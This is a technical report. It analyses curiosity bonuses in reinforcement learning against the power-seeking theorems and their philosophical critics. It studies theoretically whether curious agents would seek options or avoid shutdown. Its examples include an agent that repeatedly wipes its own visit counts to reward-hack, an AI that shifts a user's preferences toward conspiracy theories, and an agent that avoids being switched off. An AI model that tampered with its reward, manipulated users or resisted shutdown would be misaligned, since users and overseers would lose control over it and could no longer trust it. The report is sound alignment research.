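The easiest repair is to ignore the change until it has happened. Let r_t be the list of bonuses that the states would pay if the agent arrived in them now. A snapshot planner repeats four steps:

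1. Work out r_t from the current learning state.
2. Find the best policy, assuming that r_t will never change.
3. Take the first action of that policy.
4. Update the learning state, and start again.

In step 2 the planner solves an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward, so the theorems apply in full to the plan it makes there.

But the agent does not carry out its plans. Suppose the robot has visited the hall five times and the workshop four times, and gets a count bonus. The bonus for the next visit would be 0.41 in the hall and 0.45 in the workshop, so the snapshot planner decides to go to the workshop and stay there for ever. After two visits, the next bonus in the workshop would be only 0.38, so the planner decides to go to the hall and stay there for ever. Theorem 6.13 is about where a far-sighted agent ends up, and this agent never settles anywhere.

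The frozen version of the theorems is more informative when an action is irreversible, because the agent cannot undo it by replanning. Even then, a guarantee for each moment is weaker than a guarantee for the agent's whole life. For the far-sighted robot with a hundred rooms to settle in, at most one in 101 rearrangements of any single list of bonuses favours the off state. But the list changes at every step, and a different rearrangement can favour the off state each time. After fifty steps, the argument no longer rules out that the robot has switched off under 50 of the 101 rearrangements.

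### What foresight changes

An anticipating planner maximises the bonuses it will actually receive, accounting for how its own visits will shrink them. For example, suppose the robot is at a junction with two one-way doors, each leading to a new room. One room has a single place to stand. The other has ten, and the robot can step from any of them to any other. The robot receives the count bonus, and γ is 0.9.

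To the snapshot planner, every new place pays 1 per step indefinitely, so either room is worth 10 and the planner is indifferent.

The anticipating planner knows that the bonus for the single place will shrink, so that room is worth only about 4.5, like the workshop under the same bonus. In the larger room it can walk round all ten places and collect 1 at each, then go round again for 0.71 each, and so on. One round of ten payments of 1 is worth 6.5 after discounting. Each further round starts ten steps later, so its weight falls by a factor of 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. The total is

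6.5 × (1 + 0.35/√2 + 0.35²/√3 + …) ≈ 8.8.

So the anticipating planner takes the larger room, and by a wide margin.

| Planner and bonus | γ | Room with one place | Room with ten places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot, count bonus | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Anticipating, count bonus | 0.9 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Anticipating, first-visit bonus | 0.9 | 1 | 6.5 |
| Snapshot, count bonus | 0.99 | 100 | 100 |
| Anticipating, count bonus | 0.99 | 16.4 | 43.9 |

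The larger room's advantage grows as the agent discounts future rewards less. The larger room is worth about twice as much as the smaller one at γ = 0.9 and 2.7 times as much at γ = 0.99, and the ratio approaches √10, or about 3.2, as γ approaches 1.

The snapshot planner's indifference also disappears if the larger room is one step further away. The planner then values the larger room at 9 and the smaller room at 10, so it goes into the smaller room and is stuck there with a total of 4.5. The anticipating planner still prefers the larger room, by 7.9 to 4.5.

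The curious robot benefits from having options for a different reason than the agents in the theorems do. An agent with a fixed reward benefits from having ten places to go because one may be much better than the rest, and it can then stay there. The curious robot finds all ten equally rewarding at first, and it benefits from having ten because each becomes less rewarding as the robot learns about it.

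### Adding the learning state to the state

If the trouble is that the agent can't see the learning state, the designer can show it to the agent. SOFE (Stationary Objectives for Exploration), the method of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, does this by defining a new state as the pair of what the agent observes and the current learning state φ. The robot's state is then "in the hall, having visited the hall three times and the workshop once" instead of "in the hall". The next visit to the hall gives a bonus of 1/√4 whenever the robot is in that state, so the bonus is a fixed function of the state and the problem is an ordinary MDP again. An optimal policy for this enlarged MDP is also optimal for the original problem, because the transitions and rewards are the same in both.

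*Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* used the same technique for environments with a memory of a few steps. Curiosity needs a longer memory, since a visit can affect the bonus forever. The technique remains workable if a compact φ contains everything about the past that matters to the bonus, and the agent can update φ from its latest step alone. Visit counts meet both conditions, because each step raises one count by one. For E3B, a bonus for image-based environments that measures how unfamiliar an observation's features are, φ is a matrix that summarizes the features seen so far. For a bonus that rewards visiting states evenly and models past visits as a bell curve, φ is the curve's mean and variance. Creus Castanyer and colleagues do not build such a summary for the prediction-error bonuses of Pathak and of Burda, where the changing part is the weights of a neural network. In principle,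 φ could be the weights themselves, but this would add as many numbers to the state as the network has weights.

#### Does it work in practice?

The method keeps the reward fixed but makes the state much larger. Creus Castanyer and colleagues hypothesized that neural networks handle a larger state better than a changing reward. They tested this on mazes of 32 by 32 cells and on a large three-dimensional map with lava, water and jump pads. Agents that could see their counts generally covered more ground than agents that received the same bonus but could not see them.

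In one of the mazes, the agent also had to find a goal that took a sequence of 75 coordinated actions to reach. Three learning algorithms came close to perfect performance, but only when they used the enlarged state. One of them had a recurrent network, whose memory could in theory have let it learn to keep count on its own, but it still did better when given the counts.

The gains were less consistent on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and reaches the goal in the far corner only by going right every time. The comparison method was DeRL, which trains one policy to explore and another to perform the task. On the largest grid, 30 by 30, the learning algorithm DQN averaged 0.42 with SOFE and 0.10 with DeRL, out of a possible score of about 1. With another algorithm, A2C, DeRL scored higher than SOFE on four of the five grid sizes.

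The most telling test of foresight was a small one in which the researchers took agents that had learned to explore while observing their visit counts, then falsified the counts to mark every cell of a maze as visited except one. The agents headed for that cell, so they had learned to act on the record of their past visits and to treat a cell recorded as unvisited as a goal.

#### What the theorems give in the enlarged world

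In the enlarged MDP, the value of a policy is again a visit distribution multiplied by a reward vector, but the vector now has an entry for every combination of place and learning state. The theorems require the vector to have finitely many entries. With the first-visit bonus it does, because the learning state is a list of the places visited. If each state also records whether the robot has just entered its room for the first time, a building with N rooms has at most N × 2^N enlarged states, which is 10,240 for ten rooms and about 10³² for a hundred.

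Visit counts can grow without limit, so the count bonus gives an infinite number of enlarged states. The theorist has to cap the counts, say at 10,000 visits, where the bonus has fallen to 0.01. With the cap, the choice between the two rooms meets the conditions of Proposition 6.9. Standing forever in one spot of the larger room passes through visits 1, 2, 3 and so on, exactly as standing in the smaller room does. The larger room's options therefore contain a copy of the smaller room's, and for most reward functions on the enlarged states the larger room is at least as likely to be optimal. The count bonus also favors the larger room when γ is 0.9, since the anticipating planner's value is 8.8 for the larger room and 4.5 for the smaller. Most of the other reward functions in its orbit would make odd bonuses, since a rearrangement can reward the third visit to the hall but not the second.

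Adding the visit count to the state removes an obstacle to applying Proposition 6.9 in the robot's ordinary building, where the robot can walk back to the hall in which it made its choice. Returning to the hall now puts the robot in a different state, with a higher count, until the count reaches the cap.

The theorem about where far-sighted agents end up does much worse. It ranks policies by their average reward over an endless future, and in a finite world the average count bonus falls to zero under every policy. The bonuses from n visits to one place add up to less than 2√n. Over T steps in S places, the total is largest when the agent divides its steps evenly, and even then it is less than 2√(S·T), so the average per step is below 2√(S/T). For a hundred rooms and a million steps, that bound is 0.02, and it keeps falling towards zero as the agent takes more steps. Under the first-visit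 bonus, the average for the same rooms and steps is at most 0.0001.

Every policy therefore has a long-run average reward of zero, so all policies are optimal. Theorem 6.13 still holds for the orbit because its definition of "most" excludes indifferent reward functions, but the count bonus itself favours neither side.

Capping the counts does not make the result hold. If the bonus stays at 0.01 after the cap, the agent can average 0.01 in every room, so the rooms still tie. Any preference for the rooms over a state that gives no reward, such as being off, would then depend on a constant that the theorist chose arbitrarily.

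### Scoring whole histories

A history is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. The history determines the agent's learning state at each step, which determines the bonus at that step. The total bonus is therefore a fixed function of the history, even though the bonus changes as the agent learns.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that a problem with changing rewards can be converted into an ordinary MDP, given any utility function over histories of a fixed length. They consider an AI system that serves a person whose preferences change, partly because of what the system does. The person's state of mind, θ, plays the same formal role as a curious agent's learning state, because the reward for a given step depends on it. The proof of their Theorem 2 replaces each state with the whole history up to that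 point and sets every reward to zero except the last, which equals the utility of the complete history. A policy is optimal in the new MDP exactly when it is optimal under the chosen utility function.

So the theorems can in principle apply to histories, but the result depends on what a history contains. Suppose the robot has ten steps to spend, ten places to go, and a closet that it cannot leave. If a history records only the places the robot sees, entering the closet at the first step leaves one possible history. Going to the workshop leaves at least a billion, since the robot can be in any of ten places on each of the nine remaining steps. By Turner and Tadepalli's counting argument, for any utility function over such histories, at least a billion of every billion and one rearrangements of its values make the workshop at least as good a first step as the closet. With a fixed reward on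 each place and a far-sighted robot, the corresponding figure is only ten in eleven, because the robot has only ten other places to settle.

If the history also records the robot's commands, there are as many possible histories after the closet as after the workshop, because a robot in the closet can still issue any command, even though none has any effect. These histories can be paired and their utilities swapped, so for every rearrangement that favours the workshop there is one that favours the closet. As Turner noted on AXRP, the tendency to favour the workshop then disappears.

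Some curiosity bonuses depend only on what the agent sees, such as a bonus for visiting places, while others also depend on what it does. Many designers count pairs of a place and an action, so the agent also gets a bonus for trying a new button in a familiar room. This changes the value of being stuck. Suppose the robot has ten commands, and none of them has any effect in the room with one place. If the bonus counts pairs, the robot gets a bonus of 1 the first time it tries each command, and the room's value rises from 4.5 to 8.8. The room with ten places now has a hundred pairs and a value of 10.0. That is about 14 per cent more than the smaller room's value, whereas before it was nearly double. Prediction-error bonuses also depend on the agent's actions, because the forward model takes the action as an input.

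### When only the end point matters

Some changing bonuses amount to something much simpler than an arbitrary function of the history. Information gain, measured as the fall in the agent's uncertainty, is the clearest case. Write H₀ for the uncertainty at the start and H_t for the uncertainty after t steps. The gain at each step is the uncertainty before it minus the uncertainty after it, so the total over T steps is

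(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T.

When the gains are added up, the intermediate uncertainties cancel, leaving the initial uncertainty minus the final one. If the uncertainty goes from 10 bits to 7, stays at 7 and then falls to 2, the gains are 3, 0 and 5, which add up to 10 − 2 = 8. Hu and colleagues proved this result for their search agent. The other common definition of information gain, the divergence between old and new beliefs, can differ from the fall in uncertainty on a single observation. For an agent that correctly updates its beliefs about facts that do not change, the two are equal on average, so the expected total is the same.

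An agent that maximises this total without discounting aims only to minimise the uncertainty left at the end. The bonus for a given observation shrinks as the agent learns, but the agent's preference for less final uncertainty stays the same. Theorems about utilities over final outcomes, such as Tarsney's, could therefore apply to the bonus.

Discounting spoils the cancellation, though in an orderly way. Over an endless future the discounted total becomes

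H₀ − (1 − γ)(H₁ + γH₂ + γ²H₃ + …).

The subtracted term is a weighted average of the uncertainty at all later times. A discounting agent therefore behaves as if it were penalized at every step, at a fixed rate, for its remaining uncertainty. With γ = 0.9, an agent that resolves 10 bits of uncertainty at the first step gets a discounted return of 10. An agent that resolves 5 bits at the first step and the other 5 ten steps later gets 6.7, although it also resolves 10 bits in total.

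The count bonus has a similar property. Without discounting, the total bonus from a place depends only on how many times the agent has been there, so the overall total depends only on the final visit counts, not on the order of the visits. The bonus shrinks with each visit to the same place, so the total is larger when the agent spreads its visits out. Twelve steps in one room give 5.6, six in each of two rooms give 7.3, and one in each of twelve rooms gives 12.

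Learning progress also telescopes if the agent always measures its error on the same test, so the total is the starting error minus the final error. But if the agent measures each fall in error on a different event, the terms need not cancel. And if the designer rewards falls in error but doesn't penalize rises, the agent can be rewarded twice for the same progress by forgetting and relearning.

Prediction-error rewards do not telescope, because they depend on the level of error and not on its change. For example, one agent's errors might be 4, 2, 1 and 0 over four steps, and another's 4, 4, 4 and 0. Learning progress gives each agent a total reward of 4. Prediction error gives the quick learner 7 and the slow learner 12, although they finish with equally good models. In a noisy environment, the prediction-error reward never stops, as with the lamp that flashes red or green at random.

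| Bonus | Undiscounted total depends on | Long-run average in a finite world |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | Number of states visited | 0 |
| Count (1/√n) | Final number of visits to each state | 0 |
| Information gain about fixed facts | Final uncertainty | 0 |
| Learning progress on a fixed test | Final error | 0 |
| Prediction error | The whole path | The error that noise keeps up |

Only the last bonus in the table can make some long-run behaviors more rewarding than others, which the long-run theorem needs in order to rank them. It can do this because it fails to measure learning.

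### Which behaviour counts as optimal?

Snapshot and anticipating planners choose differently even though they have the same bonus and information. Carroll and colleagues give reasons for caution about calling the snapshot planner bad and the anticipating planner good.

In their framework, a policy is optimal with respect to θ if it earns the most reward when every step is scored by θ, even steps where the person's actual state of mind is different. If no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that can arise, they call the problem normatively ambiguous. The power-seeking theorems are about ordinary MDPs, which have only one reward function, so this ambiguity cannot arise in them.

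Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, a user to whom an AI system can show conspiracy theories. In his natural state Bob never wants to see them, but once he believes in them he always does. The system could maximise either of two clearly defined quantities. Real-time reward evaluates each moment by Bob's state of mind at that moment. To maximise it, the system should convert him whenever it has more than two steps, because the first step gives a reward of −100 and every later one gives +100. Initial reward evaluates every moment by his initial state of mind, and to maximise it the system should leave him alone.

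In the case of curiosity, the anticipating planner maximises real-time reward. The snapshot planner maximises initial reward, except that it treats its current learning state as the initial one at every step. The robot's count bonus is also normatively ambiguous in the technical sense, because no single policy is best both for the bonuses it gets when the hall is new, which favour settling in the hall, and for those it gets when the workshop is new, which favour settling in the workshop.

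Adding the learning state to the MDP's state does not remove the ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues consider this proposal and see two ways to read it. On one reading, the agent judges each step by the learning state at that step, which implicitly chooses real-time reward. On the other, the proposal leaves the choice open. SOFE takes the first course. Its claim that the enlarged problem has the same optimal policies as the original holds because both add up the bonuses as they arrive. That choice is sensible for a designer who wants thorough exploration, but the theorems about the enlarged MDP depend on it.

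A fair defense of the anticipating planner is that a shift in wants may not be a change of reward. Carroll and colleagues raise this doubt themselves, noting that someone who has just had breakfast does not want another one, but that it is debatable whether their preferences have changed. Curiosity often looks like this. The defense is persuasive for information gain, because the telescoping sum shows a fixed preference for less uncertainty even as the bonus shrinks. The snapshot planner misjudges how much each option would satisfy that preference. The paper has a similar example of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who will hate the life once he has it. Planning with his initial reward sends him into poetry anyway, just as the frozen bonus sent the robot into the smaller room because it was one step closer.

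For other bonuses the reply is weaker, because an agent that anticipates its own learning state also has a reason to tamper with it. Carroll and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a simple case with two reward functions and a one-way switch between them. If the best average reward after the switch is higher than any policy could earn without it, switching is optimal under real-time reward when the planning horizon is long enough.

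Suppose the robot in the single-place room has a button that wipes its visit counts, and pressing it takes one step that earns no bonus. With γ = 0.9, standing still was worth 4.5, while pressing the button after every third visit is worth 6.1. The anticipating planner therefore keeps erasing its own memory so that the room counts as new again. Its long-run average bonus is also positive, about 0.57 per step, which removes the ties that made the long-run theorem uninformative. The snapshot planner never presses the button, because in its calculation pressing only wastes a step. An agent rewarded with the signed version of information gain has no reason to press either. It would lose as many bits by wiping its beliefs as it would gain by relearning them, and the loss would come first.

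## What can a theorem about most rewards say about one designed bonus?

The power-seeking theorems concern families of reward functions, whereas a curiosity bonus is a single chosen formula. Turner and colleagues note that their results hold even when everyone knows the reward function. In that case, the results apply to the function's orbit, meaning all the versions made by swapping which states get which rewards. Most of those versions favour keeping options open, but the known one may be an exception, like the reward that gave the robot 2 for every step it spent switched off.

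We can prove more than this for some curiosity bonuses. The symmetry argument below and the calculations with robots and rooms are original, though each step is standard.

### An orbit with one member

Suppose a robot can reach ten places, has not yet visited any of them, and receives a count bonus of 1/√n on its nth visit to a place. Swapping the labels of the hall and the workshop would turn a fixed reward for being in the workshop into a fixed reward for being in the hall. But the swap leaves the count bonus unchanged, because the first visit to either place still gives 1 and the second still gives 0.71. All 3,628,800 ways to relabel the ten places leave the bonus unchanged, so its orbit has only one member.

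Suppose a theorem says that option B does at least as well as option A for most reward functions in every orbit. If an orbit has only one member, B must do at least as well as A for that member, or the theorem would be false. The count bonus is the only member of its orbit, so wherever such a theorem holds, the count bonus must make B at least as good as A.

Adding the visit counts to the robot's state, as in the previous section, seems to offer a larger orbit, because the bonus becomes a fixed list of numbers that a theorist can shuffle. Suppose there are two places, counting stops at three visits, and each place's bonus depends only on its own count. The list then has six entries, with 1, 0.71 and 0.58 for the hall and the same for the workshop. There are 90 distinct ways to arrange them. In 7 of the 90, neither place's bonus ever rises from one visit to the next, and only 1 of those 7,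 the count bonus, treats the two places alike. With ten places and ten visits to each, there are about 10⁹² arrangements, and only one is the count bonus.

Turner and Tadepalli's definition allows for this problem by letting a theorist specify a set of permitted parameters and ignore any permutation that leads outside it. If the permitted bonuses are those that treat all places alike and shrink with each visit, every other arrangement is excluded, which again leaves only the count bonus.

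### What symmetry proves about the bonus itself

The conclusion about a single voter also has a direct proof that involves no voting. Let N(s) be the number of times the robot has already visited place s, and let the robot choose between A and B. Suppose there is a relabelling φ of the places that meets two conditions:

- every place s has the same count as its counterpart φ(s);
- if the robot could follow some sequence of places after choosing A, it could follow the relabelled sequence after choosing B.

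The argument then takes five steps.

1. Take the best sequence available after A.
2. Relabel every place in it. By the second condition, the robot can follow the new sequence after B.
3. Compare the two sequences step by step. Each place starts with the same count as its counterpart, and φ never merges two places, so the robot revisits a place in one sequence exactly when it revisits the counterpart in the other.
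4. A third visit in one sequence is therefore a third visit in the other, and it gives the same bonus. The discounted totals are equal.
5. So the robot can earn at least as much after B as the most it could earn after A.

When chance is involved, the same steps work for a plan and the probabilities of all the sequences it can lead to. The result holds at every discount rate and for all bonuses that depend only on the number of visits, not just most of them.

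B would be at least as good even if the bonus grew with each visit instead of shrinking, so that the robot preferred familiar places. The shape of the bonus only affects whether B is strictly better. In the earlier example of a room with one place and a room with ten, the count bonus made the larger room worth 8.8 and the smaller one 4.5 at γ = 0.9. A robot that preferred familiar places would stand still in either room and value the rooms equally.

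Not all bonuses have this symmetry. Count bonuses and first-visit bonuses do, but a prediction-error bonus usually doesn't, because the forward model's random starting weights make its first guesses worse for some places than for others, so relabelling the places changes the bonus. Information gain has the symmetry only if the agent's initial beliefs treat the places alike. The copy must also be exact. The result concerns what is best for the robot over its whole future, so it predicts the choices of an anticipating planner but not those of a snapshot planner.

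### How experience undoes the symmetry

The equal-count condition is easy to meet on the robot's first day but hard to meet afterwards. Suppose one one-way door leads to a room with 100 places and another leads to a room with 4. Inside either room, the robot can stand still or step to any other place in that room. The larger room contains exact copies of the smaller one, so a robot with a blank record should prefer the larger room. The table shows the largest undiscounted count bonus the robot can earn over the next 100 steps.

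| What the robot has done so far | Room with 100 places | Room with 4 places |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 35 |
| Visited each of the 100 places 100 times | 10 | 35 |

In the familiar room, every step is at best a 101st visit, so it earns a bonus of at most about 0.1. In the new room, the robot can visit each of the four places 25 times, for a total bonus of about 8.6 per place. The building is the same in both rows, but relabelling can no longer match the four unvisited places with four others that have the same visit count.

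Over runs longer than about 1,600 steps, the larger room is better again, because a robot that keeps circling four places uses up their bonuses much faster.

Once the robot has experience, it also has an orbit. Its record has 100 places with a count of 100 and 4 places with a count of 0, and the orbit consists of the 4,598,126 ways to choose which four are unvisited. The larger room contains 25 separate copies of the smaller one, so by Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem the smaller room can be strictly better in at most 1 of every 26 arrangements. It is strictly better in only 401 arrangements, those that put at least three of the four unvisited places in the smaller room.

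The robot's actual record is one of the 401, and the robot produced it in an ordinary way, by spending all its time in one room. The counting theorem is correct about the 4.6 million arrangements, but an agent that explores tends to use up the places it can easily reach, so its record is far from a random draw from those arrangements.

### Permuting what the agent is curious about

A more natural choice is to permute the values of items, as Turner and Tadepalli do for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They describe a reward by four numbers, the value of each kind of item on display at the end, and permute only those four. If an algorithm that can explore several rooms trains an agent to stay in the first room for its key, then after the values of key and sword are swapped it trains an agent to leave and get the sword. An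 algorithm that never finds its way out of the first room, such as the older method DQN, trains an agent that stays there under every permutation.

A curious agent can have weights of this kind too. Suppose a robot can observe colour, sound, temperature and texture, and is curious about them with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Behind door A it can observe only colour, and behind door B the other three. If the robot goes wherever it can observe its most heavily weighted feature, it chooses A only when colour has weight 4, which happens in 6 of the 24 permutations. It chooses B in the other 18, or 3/4 of them, which is the minimum that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem guarantees when one set of options contains three copies of the other.

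A robot that plans ahead may choose B more often. Suppose it takes one look per step, and the nth look at a feature gives a reward of that feature's weight divided by √n. Over a long run of T steps, the best plan divides the looks in proportion to the squared weights, and the total reward is about 2√T times the square root of the sum of those squares. The robot therefore chooses the door with the larger sum. With colour at 4, door A's sum is 16 and door B's is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, so the robot still chooses A in those 6 permutations. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, door A's sum is at most 25 and door B's is at least 16 + 9 + 4 = 29, so the robot chooses B in all 24.

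All 24 versions are bonuses that somebody might plausibly build, unlike the shuffled lists of visit numbers. The fraction is little help to engineers who set the weights by hand, because they know which of the 24 they have and can work out what it does. It is more useful for Pathak and colleagues' method, where a trained network produces the features and nobody knows beforehand which aspects of the world they will capture. The orbit then represents real uncertainty about the bonus, though the 24 versions may not be equally likely.

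### From most goals to what an agent does

Philosophers disagree about how far we can predict an agent's behavior from what would serve many goals. Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things would make an agent's goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations. Bostrom infers from this the second, Goal Pursuit, that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Neither claim covers how much power the agents would seek, so Thorstad adds a third and much stronger one, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that they would pursue those things to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for existential risk needs this third claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not establish it.

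People often don't pursue things that would help them realize their goals. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) makes the same point. Being a billionaire might help Gallow, who is still unlikely to try to become one because the money isn't worth the time it would take to earn.

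This objection weakens when the reward is a known formula. For a robot that maximises only the count bonus, the values of 8.8 and 4.5 account for the whole future, including the steps needed to reach each room, so the robot will pursue the room with the higher value. If a designer adds the bonus to a task reward, the bonus weight determines how much task reward the robot will give up to enter the larger room. With a weight of 1, it will give up as much as 4.3 in discounted task reward, and with a weight of 0.1, no more than 0.43. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Such an account is hard to give for goals in general, but it is easy here because promoting a bonus means raising its expected discounted total.

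Knowing the formula for a count bonus also removes a reason for reassurance. Thorstad doubts that agents will pursue what would help them, because other values can weigh against it, as they do for a person who doesn't rob a bank for the money. A count bonus has no term for anyone's welfare, so this reason doesn't apply to an agent driven by that bonus alone.

#### Does it matter what the rearranged goals would do?

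Thorstad's sharpest criticism of the theorems is that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, and most rearrangements of those values have no influence on it. Thorstad also rejects the reply that the agent could easily have had one of the other sets of values, using the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a robber, but that doesn't show that the helper came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options multiplies the rearrangements that favour crime without making crime much more likely.

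This criticism is even stronger against shuffled curiosity bonuses, because someone trying to reward novelty would not come close to writing a bonus for the third visit but not the second. The 401 records show the same thing about experience. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner's later essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, goes further and argues against predicting what training will produce by counting possible functions. A reply to the essay points out that some systems, such as those that plan by searching a tree of moves, do maximise reward directly.

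The criticism doesn't apply to the symmetry argument, because that argument compares two futures under the agent's actual bonus. It partly applies to the feature weights. Thorstad proposes adding assumptions about how an agent learns and what it trains on. For learned features, those are the assumptions we would need to treat 18 in 24 as a probability.

Thorstad also proposes a test case that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does nothing but count sheep, for example. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad sees two ways to respond. Either agents would tend to enter Dreamland, which would give designers an easy way to neutralise them, or a sophisticated agent would see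 that all those states are much the same, which would mean that counting states was never a good guide to behaviour.

Which of the two a curious agent prefers depends on its bonus formula. A count bonus that treats every sheep as a new state makes Dreamland attractive. A new Dreamland of 100 states would give the robot a total bonus of 100 over 100 steps, compared with 35 in a new room of 4 places. Random network distillation would soon treat the next sheep as familiar, and information gain would give no bonus once the agent was sure how the sequence would continue.

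#### Random goals and curious ones

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent, called Sia, has desires drawn at random. Every possible world is equally likely to satisfy them, and learning how well one world would satisfy them reveals nothing about the others. In a one-off choice between any two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either. Gallow still finds three biases. When there are more than two options, Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, if its desires are also normally distributed. In choices that unfold over time, it is biased towards keeping its desires and towards acts that allow more choices later.

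In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If the values of ten prizes are drawn independently from one distribution, the first is Sia's favourite one time in ten, so Sia waits nine times in ten. Gallow warns against reading this as a drive to survive. If Sia could either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice after every round it survived, it would probably play, because roulette leads to more choices. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

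Little of this applies to a curious agent, because its desires are far from independent. A first-visit bonus that gives 1 for one new place gives 1 for every new place. This is why the symmetry argument can give a definite answer where Gallow gets even odds. The bias against chance can also reverse. An agent with an information-gain bonus earns nothing by opening a box it knows is empty, and one bit by opening a box that is equally likely to hold a red or a green ball. More choices do not always mean more novelty, either. If every round of roulette looks the same to a robot with a first-visit bonus, the later rounds earn it no bonus.

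Of the items on Bostrom's list, Gallow finds keeping one's desires the most plausible. Suppose Sia can later pick the better of two outcomes if it keeps its desires, but will end up with a third if it changes them. When the values of the outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, the better of the two beats the third two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, disputes that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. A curious agent complicates the question because its formula stays fixed, but it does not try to preserve its current ranking of places. The bonus rewards exploring, which changes that ranking.

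#### Tarsney's general theorem

Tarsney defends more of the original idea than Gallow or Thorstad, partly in reply to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. In Tarsney's model, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes). The agent's utility function is random, with every permutation of it equally likely, no range of utilities ruled out, and no chance that all outcomes have the same utility.

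If one option offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is certain to choose it. When the larger set contains only a relabelled copy of the smaller one, as in Turner and colleagues' work, the odds that the agent chooses the larger set are only guaranteed to be at least even. They are better than even if no part of the copy touches the edges of the larger set.

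The result about certainty is the most useful one for a known bonus, because its proof works for any non-uniform utility function, whether or not anyone knows what that function is. It applies, for example, to an agent that maximises undiscounted information gain, as long as the outcomes record what the agent has learned, because such an agent has a fixed preference for less uncertainty at the end. The theorem stops applying to a robot with a first-visit bonus once the robot has been everywhere, because every future then gives it zero and its utility function is uniform. Tarsney also assumes that agents are certain their utilities will not change. A snapshot planner meets this condition, although its belief is false.

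Tarsney also describes limits of the approach. Real choices usually involve trade-offs, so one option rarely offers everything another does. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options in a way that predicts a random agent's choice. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over a lottery. With ten rooms, the robot could rule out one room and go to one of the other nine at random, or make one room three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that finds one room bad and the rest good should rule out the bad one, while an agent that finds one room good and the rest bad should favour the good one.

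A robot with a first-visit bonus is each of these agents at different times. The table shows its chance of reaching a new room on the next step.

| Rooms not yet visited, out of ten | Rule out one room | Favour one room |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Knowing the formula removes Tarsney's difficulty at any given moment, because anyone can work out which option the robot prefers. But that preference changes as the robot explores. At first it prefers options that avoid repeats, and near the end it prefers options that let it reach one particular room.

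#### How much power, and at whose expense?

Tarsney and Gallow also disagree about how likely power-seeking must be to be worrying. Gallow stresses that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are very unlikely to pick either. Tarsney replies, in effect, that the odds need not be high, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. Tarsney adds that the theorems predict most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and may predict little in a world of many rivals, where seeking power has risks and other drawbacks. When the bonus is known, the dispute about odds largely disappears, and the remaining uncertainty is about the world the agent will act in.

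Thorstad's objection to the final step, from power-seeking to catastrophe, still applies almost in full. In the theorems, power means the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that an agent may want power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human extinction. Similarly, a state can seek power without obliterating its competitors, since it may give some weight to their people's welfare.

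For an agent whose only reward is a curiosity bonus, that weight is zero, and the outcome depends on how much novelty it gets from people. Gallow remarks that a future without people might offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions. People also do unfamiliar things, so a curious agent could lose a lot of bonus by removing them. But they may also keep it from reaching places it has not yet seen. The symmetry argument doesn't show which effect is larger, because it compares only futures that match step for step, and no future without people exactly matches one with them.

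## Would a curious agent avoid being shut down?

The symmetry argument from the previous section applies only while the robot still has somewhere new to go. It treats the off state as one more place, with its own count bonus. If the robot can reach an ordinary place it has never visited and stand there, each step spent off has a matching step spent standing in that place, with the same bonus, so staying on is at least as good as switching off. Once the robot has visited every ordinary place, none of them matches the off state, which still has no visits, and the argument no longer applies.

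After that, the answer depends on the reward in the off state and on whether the world still contains anything new. The robot calculations below are original to this report. The robot tours a closed world of ten places in a fixed order, and its nth visit to a place gives a reward of 1/√n. It can switch itself off at any step but can never switch back on. The discount factor γ is 0.9 unless stated otherwise.

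### What does the off state pay?

Models in the literature differ in what reward an agent gets after it is shut down. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent gets the off state's reward at every step, while in Krakovna and Kramar's it gets that reward once. In a third group of models, an agent that dies gets no reward.

If being off gives no reward, the robot never chooses it. The bonuses on the tour shrink but never reach zero, so one more visit always gives more reward than no visits. This holds for both snapshot and anticipating planners.

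Now suppose the step into the off state pays a first-visit bonus of 1 and nothing afterwards. The robot will want that bonus at some point, but taking it means giving up all the others. Let b be the bonus for its next visit on the tour, and compare two plans:

- switch off now, which is worth 1;
- make one more visit and then switch off, which is worth b + γ.

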